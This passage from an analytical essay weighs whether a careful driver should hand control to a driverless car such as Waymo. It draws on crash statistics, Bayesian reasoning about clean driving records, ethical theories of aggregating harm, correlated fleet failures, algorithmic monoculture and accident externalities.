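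Waymo's partnership in this study is a reason for some caution, as is the small number of injury claims. But chance is a poor explanation for the result, because Waymo had two injury claims over a distance in which drivers of the newest cars would have had about 20. The study also partly addresses the worry about crashes that other people cause, because a liability claim alleges that the insured driver or car was responsible. Waymo's injury claim rate was 8 per cent of the rate for all drivers and 10 per cent of the rate for drivers of the newest cars, so the rate for the newest cars was about four fifths of the rate for all drivers. A new car with automatic emergency braking therefore closes only a little of the gap between the average driver and Waymo.

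The careful driver may do better than the people in that group, because it includes everyone who drives a new car, however recklessly. Neither study measures an actual group of unusually careful drivers over millions of miles, which is the comparison she would most like to see.

### What ten clean years prove

The narrowest reference class contains only the careful driver, who has driven 120,000 miles without an injury crash. She may naturally take this record as proof that the statistics describe other people.

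If injury crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of having none in *d* million miles is e^(−*rd*). For an average driver over 120,000 miles, this is e^(−3.77 × 0.12), or 64 per cent. For a break-even driver it is e^(−0.67 × 0.12), or 92 per cent. We would therefore expect her clean record whether she were exceptionally safe or average.

The ratio of the two chances, about 1.45, measures how strongly the record favours one hypothesis over the other. If she had thought before looking at her record that there was a 10 per cent chance she was a break-even driver and a 90 per cent chance she was average, her ten clean years should raise the 10 per cent to about 14. On the insurers' lower crash rates, the ratio is only 1.16. On Waymo's figures, even 700,000 clean miles over a lifetime would give a ratio of just under 9, and she would need to drive for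 about eighty years without an injury crash to reach a ratio of 20.

Insurers face the same problem when they price a policy for a customer with a short history, and their standard solution is to take a weighted average of the customer's own record and the group's. As Jang explains, the weight on the customer's own record is *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of experience and *K* is the typical random variation in one customer's results divided by the variation in underlying risk between customers. Someone's own record therefore deserves more weight if it is longer or if people differ more in risk.

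To apply this to the careful driver, we have to assume how much drivers differ. Suppose that their true rates have a mean of 3.77 per million miles and follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and a few drivers have very high ones. *K* is then about 265,000 miles, so the weight on her own record is 120/(120 + 265), or 0.31. Since her record shows no crashes, her estimated rate is 69 per cent of the average, or 2.6. In this population 16 per cent of drivers are better than Waymo's system, and her clean record raises the chance that she is one of them to only 23 per cent. This probably makes her look safer than she is, because an exponential distribution includes rates close to zero, which no driver can achieve when other people's mistakes also cause crashes.

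A clean record is much better evidence that someone isn't a terrible driver. In the first imaginary group of a hundred, each of the ten worst drivers has a 9 per cent chance of covering 120,000 miles without an injury crash, compared with 79 per cent for each of the other ninety. Ten clean years would cut the chance that a driver is among the worst ten from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent. Her record therefore gives her good reason to think she isn't dangerous, and perhaps that she is better than average, since the average includes dangerous drivers, but very little reason to think she is five or six times better.

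Injury crashes are too rare for her to learn much more than this from her own record. Near misses, speeding tickets and sudden braking are more common, so they would be more informative to the extent that they predict crashes. If she often has to brake hard, she should give that more weight than her clean record.

### What drivers believe about themselves

Most people judge their driving favourably without making any such calculation. Psychologists call the tendency to rate oneself above average the "better-than-average effect", and for driving they usually cite a 1981 paper by Ola Svenson. Bonnefon notes that most studies of drivers used fewer than 200 people, although their combined results suggest the effect is real.

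Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found the effect again among American drivers recruited online. Most of them wanted a driverless car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow such cars on public roads. This is a sensible test for riding in a car, because the system makes a person safer only if it drives better than that person. It makes less sense as a test for allowing the cars on the road, because one person's superb driving is no reason to stop a worse driver from using a car that would drive better than he does.

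The largest of these studies, *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), reports two national surveys and an experiment with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first survey, 1,745 people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent, and only 7 per cent gave a figure below 10 per cent. Those who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more safety from driverless cars, and only 11 per cent said they would ride in one that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

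Shariff and colleagues conclude that people in every demographic group vastly overestimated their own safety. The first survey can't show this by itself. In the imaginary group of a hundred, crashes would fall by 47 per cent if everyone drove like the ninety good drivers, so those ninety could truthfully claim to be much safer than average. The survey's scale also stopped at zero, so nobody could say they were worse than average.

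The second survey fixes both problems by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 per cent. According to Bonnefon, over 80 per cent of people put themselves in the better half, and 5 per cent gave themselves the top score of 100. These answers can't all be true, even if a few drivers are terrible, because only half of drivers can be in the better half. If the respondents were typical of American drivers, at least 30 in every 100 must have been wrong.

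In the same survey, slightly more than half of the respondents thought they were in the safest quarter of drivers. Even if everyone who really belongs there said so, fewer than half of the people making the claim could be right. If people's opinions of their driving had nothing to do with how well they drive, only a quarter of them would be right. So if the careful driver feels sure that she is in the top quarter, her chance of being right is probably between 25 and 50 per cent, unless she has better evidence than most people who feel the same way. Even being in the top quarter would not be enough if only 16 per cent of drivers beat the system, as in the exponential example.

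Bad drivers may also have trouble noticing that they drive badly. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, report survey findings that people who take more risks at the wheel are more likely to regard those risks as normal. They also describe a 2024 study by Agarwal and De Freitas, which found that people want less automation for themselves than for others. People judged the technology the same way in both cases, so the difference came from their high opinion of their own driving.

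Warning people about the effect helps only partly. Shariff and colleagues told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants put themselves at about the 61st percentile, while the rest put themselves at about the 73rd. They were also willing to ride with less exceptional human drivers, but the safety they demanded of driverless cars didn't clearly change. This suggests that overrating their own driving isn't the only reason people are reluctant to hand over control.

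Overconfidence matters less to step 2 than these results might suggest, at least for a system as good as Waymo's. The median respondent in the first survey believes that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like her. If her own crash rate is also 66 per cent below the average, it is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, still twice Waymo's. Her true rate is likely to be higher, because other people do not drive like her and can still hit her. So at least half of the respondents would be safer in the taxi even if they drive as well as they think they do. If the system only halved the average crash rate, the median respondent would think herself safer at the wheel, and ten years without a crash would be little evidence of whether she was right.

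## What an average leaves out: which failures, who suffers them, and whether they come together

The careful driver can now estimate how often she would have an injury crash driving herself and how often in the taxi. Both estimates count a crash that causes a sore neck the same as one that breaks a spine. They also leave out who gets hurt, and whether crashes happen one at a time or a hundred in an evening. Two systems with the same failure rate can differ in all of these ways, and such differences can give someone good reason to prefer a system that fails more often.

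### Crashes of different kinds

Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is an average across types of crash, and some types have fallen much further than others. These figures from Waymo cover the 271 million miles to June 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
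| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Jang looked at the more serious rear-end crashes involving all companies' driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars might cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang found no sign of this, since they were no more likely than human-driven cars to be standing still when hit. That is only weak reassurance, because a car that brakes too hard may still be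 moving when the car behind reaches it.

Waymo's injury crashes also tend to be less severe. About one in 60 was serious, compared with one in 18 at the benchmark rates. So the count of all injury crashes probably understates Waymo's advantage for someone who mainly fears serious injury.

Waymo had fewer injury crashes of every type in the table, so the driver can see that this record favours it without deciding how many bruises are as bad as one broken leg. The result is less certain for head-on collisions. Waymo's cars had nine that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, and a gap that small could easily be luck. She would need to weigh one kind of failure against another only if one option had fewer of the first and more of the second. The crash record has few cases like that so far, but they are common in medicine.

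### A patient who prefers more errors

Suppose 1,000 people have a suspicious growth, and 100 of the growths are dangerous cancers. A diagnostic system misses 12 of the cancers and recommends 28 needless operations, so it makes 40 errors. A doctor misses 4 of the cancers and recommends 76 needless operations, so she makes 80 errors. The system's error rate is 4 per cent and the doctor's is 8 per cent.

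Choosing the doctor means eight fewer missed cancers and 48 more needless operations. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than six times as bad as a needless operation should therefore prefer the doctor, even though she makes twice as many errors. A 40-year-old with young children might well think so, if the operation would keep her in bed for a fortnight and a missed cancer could shorten her life by decades. Given the same statistics, a man of 88 might reasonably choose the system, because surgery is dangerous at his age and a slow cancer may never trouble him.

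Every error rate contains a ranking like this. Counting a missed cancer and a needless operation as one error each means treating them as equally bad, which hardly any patient believes. A system can therefore make fewer errors than the average doctor without leaving a patient who relies on it better off, even if that patient's doctor is exactly average.

This isn't always a reason to reject the system. Many diagnostic systems produce a score, and someone chooses the score above which the system recommends surgery. If the developer lowered that threshold until the system missed only four cancers, it might recommend 50 needless operations, compared with the doctor's 76. The 40-year-old should then prefer the system. She objected to letting someone else decide how much a missed cancer matters, and a hospital could address this by asking her.

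### Who gets hurt

Waymo's airbag figures show roughly how the benefit divides between people in its cars and people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo are down from 1.06 per million miles to 0.05, or 95 per cent. Crashes that set one off in any vehicle are down from 1.61 to 0.29. Subtracting the first pair of figures from the second shows that crashes that set off airbags only in another vehicle fell from about 0.55 to 0.24, or 56 per cent. Rear-end crashes probably explain much of the gap between the two percentages, since they tend to set off airbags in the car behind but not the car in front.

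People in other vehicles therefore also gain, though less than Waymo's passengers, and pedestrians and cyclists gain a great deal. Even so, some of the people hurt in Waymo's 180 injury crashes would probably have been fine with a human driver, though nobody can tell which ones. For example, some may have run into a Waymo that had stopped where a person would have carried on.

Sometimes the people who do worse are easier to identify. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested AI systems on chest X-rays from several countries. The systems failed to diagnose disease in marginalised groups, particularly Black women, more often than qualified radiologists did.

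*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared dermatologists with well-known AI models on photographs of skin disease. Both did worse on darker skin, as earlier research had found. The new finding was that the models agreed with each other more on darker skin, whether they were right or wrong, while the dermatologists' level of agreement did not vary with skin tone. So when one model misses a disease, a second model is less likely to catch it if the patient has darker skin.

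A lower average error rate can hide a higher risk for some people. Suppose a doctor sees 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and misdiagnoses 10 per cent of each group. A new system misdiagnoses 30 of the majority patients and 20 of the minority patients. Total errors fall from 100 to 50, but a minority patient's risk doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If she assumes that the system's overall error rate of 5 per cent applies to her, she underestimates her risk by a factor of four.

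### Whether harms to different people add up

The obvious defence of such a system, that 50 errors are better than 100, depends on adding up harms to different people, which some philosophers say we cannot do. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin, to give all six an even chance. He reasoned that each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers five deaths.

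If Taurek is right, hurting fewer people is not in itself a reason to prefer driverless cars. Most people find this very hard to accept, and I know of no health service that allocates treatment on that principle.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) puts narrower limits on adding up people's losses. Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and that people's grounds for rejecting a principle are the burdens it would place on them as individuals. He imagines a technician trapped in a television station's equipment during a World Cup match, receiving painful electric shocks. Scanlon thinks we should stop the broadcast to free him, however many million viewers miss the match, because none of them loses anything comparable. But when the individual losses are equal, he allows the numbers to break the tie, so he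 would save the five.

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, applies a similar limit to driving. If a driver must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that crushes a thousand empty parked cars, he should start the rockslide. Kauppinen's rough rule is to minimise the total expected harm, leaving out harms too minor to weigh against the gravest one at stake. By this rule, no amount of time saved for commuters could justify one passenger's death, but preventing other deaths could, because those are losses of the same kind. Limits like Scanlon's and Kauppinen's therefore barely weaken the safety argument for handing over control, which mostly compares injuries with injuries.

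Kauppinen adds that the total harm can matter less than who is responsible for the danger. In his example, three students race each other into the road without looking, and a truck driver can avoid them only by swerving into a man on the pavement. He thinks the driver should not swerve, even to save three people instead of one, because the man did nothing to create the danger. Human drivers can sometimes recognise recklessness in a moment, and Kauppinen expects machines to be worse at it, so automation might reduce harm overall while shifting some of it onto innocent people. This seems right in principle, but a driver with half a second to react is unlikely to judge responsibility well, and a 93 per cent fall in injury crashes with pedestrians must have spared many innocent people.

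### When someone made worse off can complain

One can also defend the system without adding up harms across people. If it lowers every person's risk, each has a reason to accept it for her own sake. Philosophers call this judging *ex ante*, by the risks people face beforehand, rather than *ex post*, by the harms they end up suffering.

Johann Frick defended the first approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise leave them unharmed. About a thousand children would die if we chose the second vaccine, and each would lose far more than the use of a leg. Yet beforehand it seems the better choice for every child, and Frick thinks we may use it. A third vaccine would also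 save 999,000 children completely, but he treats it differently because doctors already know which thousand it would fail to protect, and those children could never have accepted it for their own sake.

This distinction fits driverless cars and medical systems quite well. If handing over control cut the careful driver's risk from 1.5 injury crashes per million miles to 0.67 and she was then hurt in the taxi, she was unlucky and would have only a weak complaint about the choice of system. The minority patient whose risk doubled is more like a child whom the third vaccine won't protect. The patient can complain before anything has gone wrong, and telling her that other patients are safer doesn't answer her complaint.

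A problem with judging beforehand is that it depends on what people have bothered to find out. If nobody checks how a diagnostic system performs on dark skin, nobody can say in advance whom it will fail, and the third vaccine looks like the second. A developer could then avoid complaints by not checking. One reply is that patients can also complain that nobody checked, at least when checking would have taken little time or money. I think this reply works, but it means the risks that matter are those a reasonable investigation would have found, and people will disagree about what is reasonable.

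Judging by outcomes has the opposite problem. Even a tiny risk will almost certainly harm someone if a million people face it, so a rule against leaving anyone with a grave complaint would forbid nearly everything, including human driving. When both options have victims, someone who judges by outcomes has to compare the two groups and needs a way to take the size of each group into account.

A complaint is also stronger if there was a good alternative. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel about job applicants whom every employer rejects because the employers all use the same software. Creel holds that those applicants could reasonably reject the arrangement if a feasible and cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. The minority patient's complaint meets this condition. If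 the hospital used the system for the majority and kept the doctor for the minority, there would be 30 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. The total of 40 is lower than the 50 from using the system for everyone, and nobody's risk would rise.

### A hundred cases a year or a million at once

Suppose a million people use a system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmed by it in a given year. We should expect an average of 100 cases a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so most years will have between 80 and 120 cases.

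Now suppose the risk comes from a single fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. If it occurs, it harms all one million people, and otherwise nobody is harmed. The expected number of people harmed each year is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 10,000.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. If *N* people each face a risk *p*, and the correlation between any two people's outcomes is *ρ*, the variance of the number harmed is

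*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation is the square root of this. It is 10 when *ρ* is 0 and 10,000 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.0001 raises it to about 100, because a million users form half a trillion pairs. Such a weak correlation would be almost impossible to detect in a trial with a few hundred people.

The difference matters to a society because hospitals can treat 100 extra patients over a year without much trouble, but no country could treat a million in a day. A shared fault also stays hidden until it causes harm. If the chance of it happening is 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of seeing no cases in a decade is 99.9 per cent, and the system would look perfect. Waymo's 271 million miles are a large sample of ordinary driving, but a very small sample of events that could affect every car at once, such as earthquakes, cyberattacks and faulty updates. Human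 drivers have shared problems too, such as ice that affects thousands of them on the same morning, but they don't all respond in the same way.

The careful driver's own risk is 1 in 10,000 in either case. If she cares only about whether she gets hurt, and the injury would be equally bad either way, correlation gives her no reason to choose one system over the other. Correlation would matter to her if help arrived more slowly because thousands of other people needed it too, or if the company went bankrupt before compensating her.

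Whether failures come together would also matter to her if her family used the system. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four family members is harmed this year is about 4 in 10,000, and the chance that all four are harmed is practically zero. If one shared fault causes them, both chances are 1 in 10,000. So whether correlation is bad for her family depends on whether she is more afraid of any one of them being harmed or of all four being harmed.

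### San Francisco's power cut

The Waymo cars that stalled in San Francisco's blackout are the best-documented case of driverless cars failing together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and that day they crossed more than 7,000 of them successfully. But in uncertain cases, a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

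The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages. Waymo told it that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. On at least 63 occasions, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to the company's hotline for first responders.

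Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called this an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. On his account, Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service sooner. So even if each car's driving decisions had been independent, the cars would still have failed together, because they all relied on the same people for help.

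Suppose 800 cars share ten human agents, and each request takes a minute. The agents can easily handle one request from each car if the requests are spread over the day, but if all the cars ask at once, the last one waits 80 minutes for its request to be resolved. Waymo has not made its real numbers public, and it declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote agents it has per car.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company that handles each car separately. Crash rates reflect hardly any of this because they leave out blocked roads. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire, when clear streets would matter even more.

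Wuhan had a similar failure on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Unlike the blackout, this failure had no obvious outside trigger, though the investigation had only begun when Reuters published its report.

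Shared software also has an advantage because a company can correct it everywhere at once. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and failed to stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo restricted its cars' driving in bad weather the same day, and then recalled all 3,791 vehicles. Regulators estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect. One car's mistake was therefore a warning about the whole fleet, whereas other drivers learn very little when one person drives into floodwater.

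The correction doesn't always work, however. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update that should have prevented it. The same article reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. When a regulator restricts a fleet, everyone who depends on it has to find another way to travel on the same day, whereas a person who loses her licence can still get a lift to work from her neighbours.

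### Second opinions from the same machine

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even under normal conditions.

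In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list, so the second firm gets the runner-up. If the second firm used its own recruiter instead, it would get a fresh judgement, which might catch a mistake in the first list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally choose even though the people they hired would be worse on average than if both had used their own recruiters.

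The theorem doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, because they aren't competing for candidates. Medicine is a closer parallel. Suppose a system misses 5 per cent of cancers and a typical doctor misses 10 per cent. If two doctors' mistakes are independent, a patient with cancer who consults both, and has further tests if either is worried, goes undiagnosed 1 per cent of the time. If she instead goes to two clinics that run the same system on the same scan, she gets the same answer twice and goes undiagnosed 5 per cent of the time. Two doctors can therefore miss fewer cancers than a more accurate system consulted twice, although they will also raise more false alarms.

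Doctors' mistakes are not independent, because doctors read the same textbooks and find the same tumours hard to see. If the second doctor misses half of the cancers that the first one missed, the two together also miss 5 per cent, and the advantage disappears. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a second human opinion.

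*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports several experiments on how much automated systems' mistakes overlap. The researchers trained sets of models on credit and census data, sometimes with the same training examples and sometimes with different ones. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared examples generally failed the same people more often, a difference not visible in the accuracy figures. The overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check on average performance by race could miss it. Building systems on a shared underlying model had mixed effects on overlap, and in the tests with images, models trained separately from scratch overlapped most.

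Toups and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial products. On one set of photographs of facial expressions, three companies' systems had error rates of 28, 34 and 39 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on about 4 per cent of the photographs, but they did so on 15 per cent. Improving one system did little to reduce these shared failures, because on average its rivals had both failed on only 10 per cent of the cases it newly got right.

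Part of this overlap may only mean that some cases are hard for everyone. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on what we count as independence and on which models and cases we include. Toups and colleagues considered difficulty but chose not to correct for it, because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person, and they had no trouble labelling the photographs themselves. If all the systems miss a patient's cancer, it makes little difference to her whether they did so because her case was hard.

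Newer AI systems seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so greater accuracy may come with less diversity. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a language model bet against each other on 50 questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was about 0.68. The formula used for the million users, *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*], then gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten together were right 67.6 per cent of the time and one alone 70.2 per cent, a difference that could be chance.

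Some researchers doubt that monoculture is a serious danger. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to threaten overall welfare gravely in its model of a hiring market. Hedden and Raghavan now argue that critics have exaggerated the problem, though Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than dozens of different ones.

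The argument about jobs works for hiring but not for medicine or driving. The number of missed diagnoses isn't fixed, so a second system can catch a cancer that the first one missed without another patient losing her diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan's other suggestion is more useful here. They accept that several different algorithms hold more information than any single one of equal quality, and propose combining them into one "ensemble". This could do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether it is practical. A hospital that plans to replace three diagnostic systems with the most accurate of them should therefore first check how often the other two caught what it missed.

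## How other people's choices change one's own risk

Some of the careful driver's risk comes from other drivers, and that risk will fall if enough of them hand over control, whatever she does. When she compares the taxi with her own driving, she leaves this out by assuming that everyone else will keep driving as they do now. Her choice affects other people's risk too, and step 3 of the argument is that the people around her would be safer if she handed over control.

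The harm she suffers in a year comes partly from her own mistakes, which also hurt others, and partly from other people's mistakes. Handing over control replaces her mistakes with the system's, so it changes the harm she does to herself and to others. We assume for now that it doesn't change the harm that other people's mistakes do to her.

Suppose an average driver's mistakes do 4 units of harm a year to her and 4 to other people. If we ignore pedestrians and cyclists, the harm that drivers do to one another equals the harm they suffer from one another, so she also suffers 4 from other people's mistakes, or 8 in total. Suppose the system's mistakes do 0.8 units of harm to its passenger and 0.8 to other people. Both figures are 80 per cent lower than the average driver's, close to Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The figure for other people may be too high, since the liability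 study by Swiss Re and Waymo (2024) found 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

### A better driver and a reluctant one

In Case A, a driver's mistakes cause her only 0.5 units of harm and cause other people the same amount. In Case B, an average driver values control at 5 units a year, so she gains from handing it over only if that spares her more than 5 units of harm a year.

| Yearly cost to her | Case A: a better driver | Case B: an average driver who values control at 5 |
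|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Only she switches | 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 | 0.8 + 4 + 5 = 9.8 |
| Everyone switches | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 5 = 6.6 |
| Everyone else switches | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 |

The Case B driver is better off by 1.8 if she keeps driving, whatever other people do. If everyone is like her and does what is best for themselves, each person ends up with a loss of 8, when it would have been 6.6 if they had all handed over control. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by refusing to cooperate, but everyone does worse if all refuse than if all cooperate.

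The Case A driver ranks the four outcomes in the same order, so her situation also looks like a prisoner's dilemma to her. But if she switches, the harm she does to other people rises from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas the Case B driver's switch reduces the harm to other people by 3.2. Even a perfectly selfless person in the Case A driver's position would therefore keep driving.

If other people switched, her risk would fall by 71 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for an average driver who also keeps driving, because other people's mistakes make up most of the danger she faces. She could urge her neighbours to hand over control and keep driving herself without contradicting herself. They might reasonably ask how she knows she is so good, since her clean record is weak evidence.

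### What decides which case a driver is in

Suppose a driver values control at *v*, and handing it over would reduce the harm to her by *s* and the harm she does to others by *t*. She gains by handing over control if *s* is greater than *v*, while people overall, including her, gain if *s* + *t* is greater than *v*. She is in Case B when *v* lies between *s* and *s* + *t*.

For the average driver, *s* and *t* are both 3.2, so the dilemma arises only if she values control at between 3.2 and 6.4. If she values it less, she has a selfish reason to hand over control. If everyone valued it at 7, they would all be worse off after switching together, at 8.6 instead of 8. For a good driver whose mistakes do 1.5 units of harm to herself and 1.5 to others, the range is only 0.7 to 1.4. The better a driver is, the less she has to value control before switching does more harm than good overall.

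If everyone is alike, each person would be better off if they all switched, so we can see what is wrong with Case B without adding up harms to different people. In a real population, a general switch would make some drivers better off and others worse off, so we must again ask whether we may add up different people's losses.

All of this assumes that handing over control doesn't change the harm from other people's mistakes. That assumption is wrong for Waymo's cars. By the earlier estimate, average drivers would have had about 320 injury collisions caused by other people's mistakes over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's cars had 115 collisions of the same types, so even if human drivers caused all of them, the cars avoided 64 per cent of the expected number.

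Dropping the assumption changes both cases. If only the Case A driver switched, the harm she faces from other people's mistakes would fall from 4 to about 1.4, and her total from 4.5 to about 2.2. To do as well by driving herself, she would have to avoid about 57 per cent of the harm that other people's mistakes would do to an average driver, which some defensive drivers may manage.

If the Case B driver alone switched, she would save 3.2 by avoiding her own mistakes and about 2.6 by avoiding other people's. The total of about 5.8 exceeds the 5 she loses by giving up control, so she should switch while most people still drive. If everyone else had switched, there would be few human mistakes left for the system to avoid. She would then save only about 3.7 by switching, so she would do better to drive herself.

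If everyone were like her, switching would stop being worthwhile once about 37 per cent of people had switched. Each person's cost would then be about 6.8, compared with about 6.1 if everyone switched. So the dilemma is milder than in the table, but too many people would still drive if each acted in their own interest.

### How much of the harm falls on other people

The worked cases assume that a driver's mistakes hurt other people as much as they hurt her. Economists call this kind of spillover an accident externality, a cost of driving that the driver doesn't pay, and have tried to measure it.

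*The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2005) gives the example of a car that runs a red light and hits a car crossing on green. Only one driver is at fault, but the crash would not have happened if either had taken the subway. If each car suffers damage *D*, each person's decision to drive added 2*D* to the total, which is twice the average cost per driver. This is true even for the driver who was not at fault.

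To test this against real costs, they compared changes in traffic density with changes in insurance costs within American states from 1987 to 1995. They estimate that one more typical driver in California raised other people's total insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. In North Dakota, where traffic is light, the estimate was $10, which they could not distinguish from zero.

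The Californian figures look too high to take literally. The average driver there paid $744 in premiums, and if all crashes involved two cars, the cost to others should be about the same. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic defend their estimates partly by saying that crashes nationally involve nearly three drivers each, but police records show an average of 1.8 vehicles. Their standard errors are also large, between a third and almost half of each estimate. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2007) later published an *Erratum* to the article. The contrast between crowded and empty states is easier to believe than any particular dollar figure.

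Another reason not to read these figures as the benefit of handing over is that they measure what happens when a driver joins or leaves the road, whereas someone who switches to a taxi still puts a car on it. In the worked cases, an average driver who stayed at home would spare other people 8 units, 4 from her own mistakes and 4 from mistakes that lead other people to crash into her. If she hands over, she spares them only 3.2, or 40 per cent as much, unless the system also avoids other people's mistakes. Applying the same 40 per cent to California would reduce the estimated spillover to roughly $690 to $1,300 a year.

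Taxis also drive empty between passengers. If a taxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, the harm to other people from each trip would double, from 0.8 to 1.6. An average driver would still help others by switching, but a driver whose mistakes cause only 1.5 in harm to other people would not.

How much other people gain also depends on who switches to the automated system. Dunn (2014), in *Technological improvement and the externality to drunk-driving*, cites an estimate by Levitt and Porter that in the 1980s, drivers with a blood alcohol level above 0.10 were 13 times more likely to cause a fatal crash. *Heterogeneity of the Accident Externality from Driving* finds that insurance claims per vehicle rise with the number of speeding tickets, which suggests that other people's costs depend on how badly people drive as well as how much they drive. This evidence is weaker because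 the number of tickets also depends on how many police are looking for violations. A careful driver stands to gain more if the drunk drivers in her city hand over control than if other careful drivers do.

### Why insurance doesn't solve the problem

In principle, charging people for the harm they do to others could remove the dilemma without forcing anyone to switch. The Case B driver would pay 4 for driving and 0.8 for handing over. The 3.2 she would save in charges, added to the 3.2 she saves herself, would outweigh the 5 she loses in control. On the original assumptions, the Case A driver would pay 0.5 for driving and 0.8 for handing over, so she would rightly keep driving.

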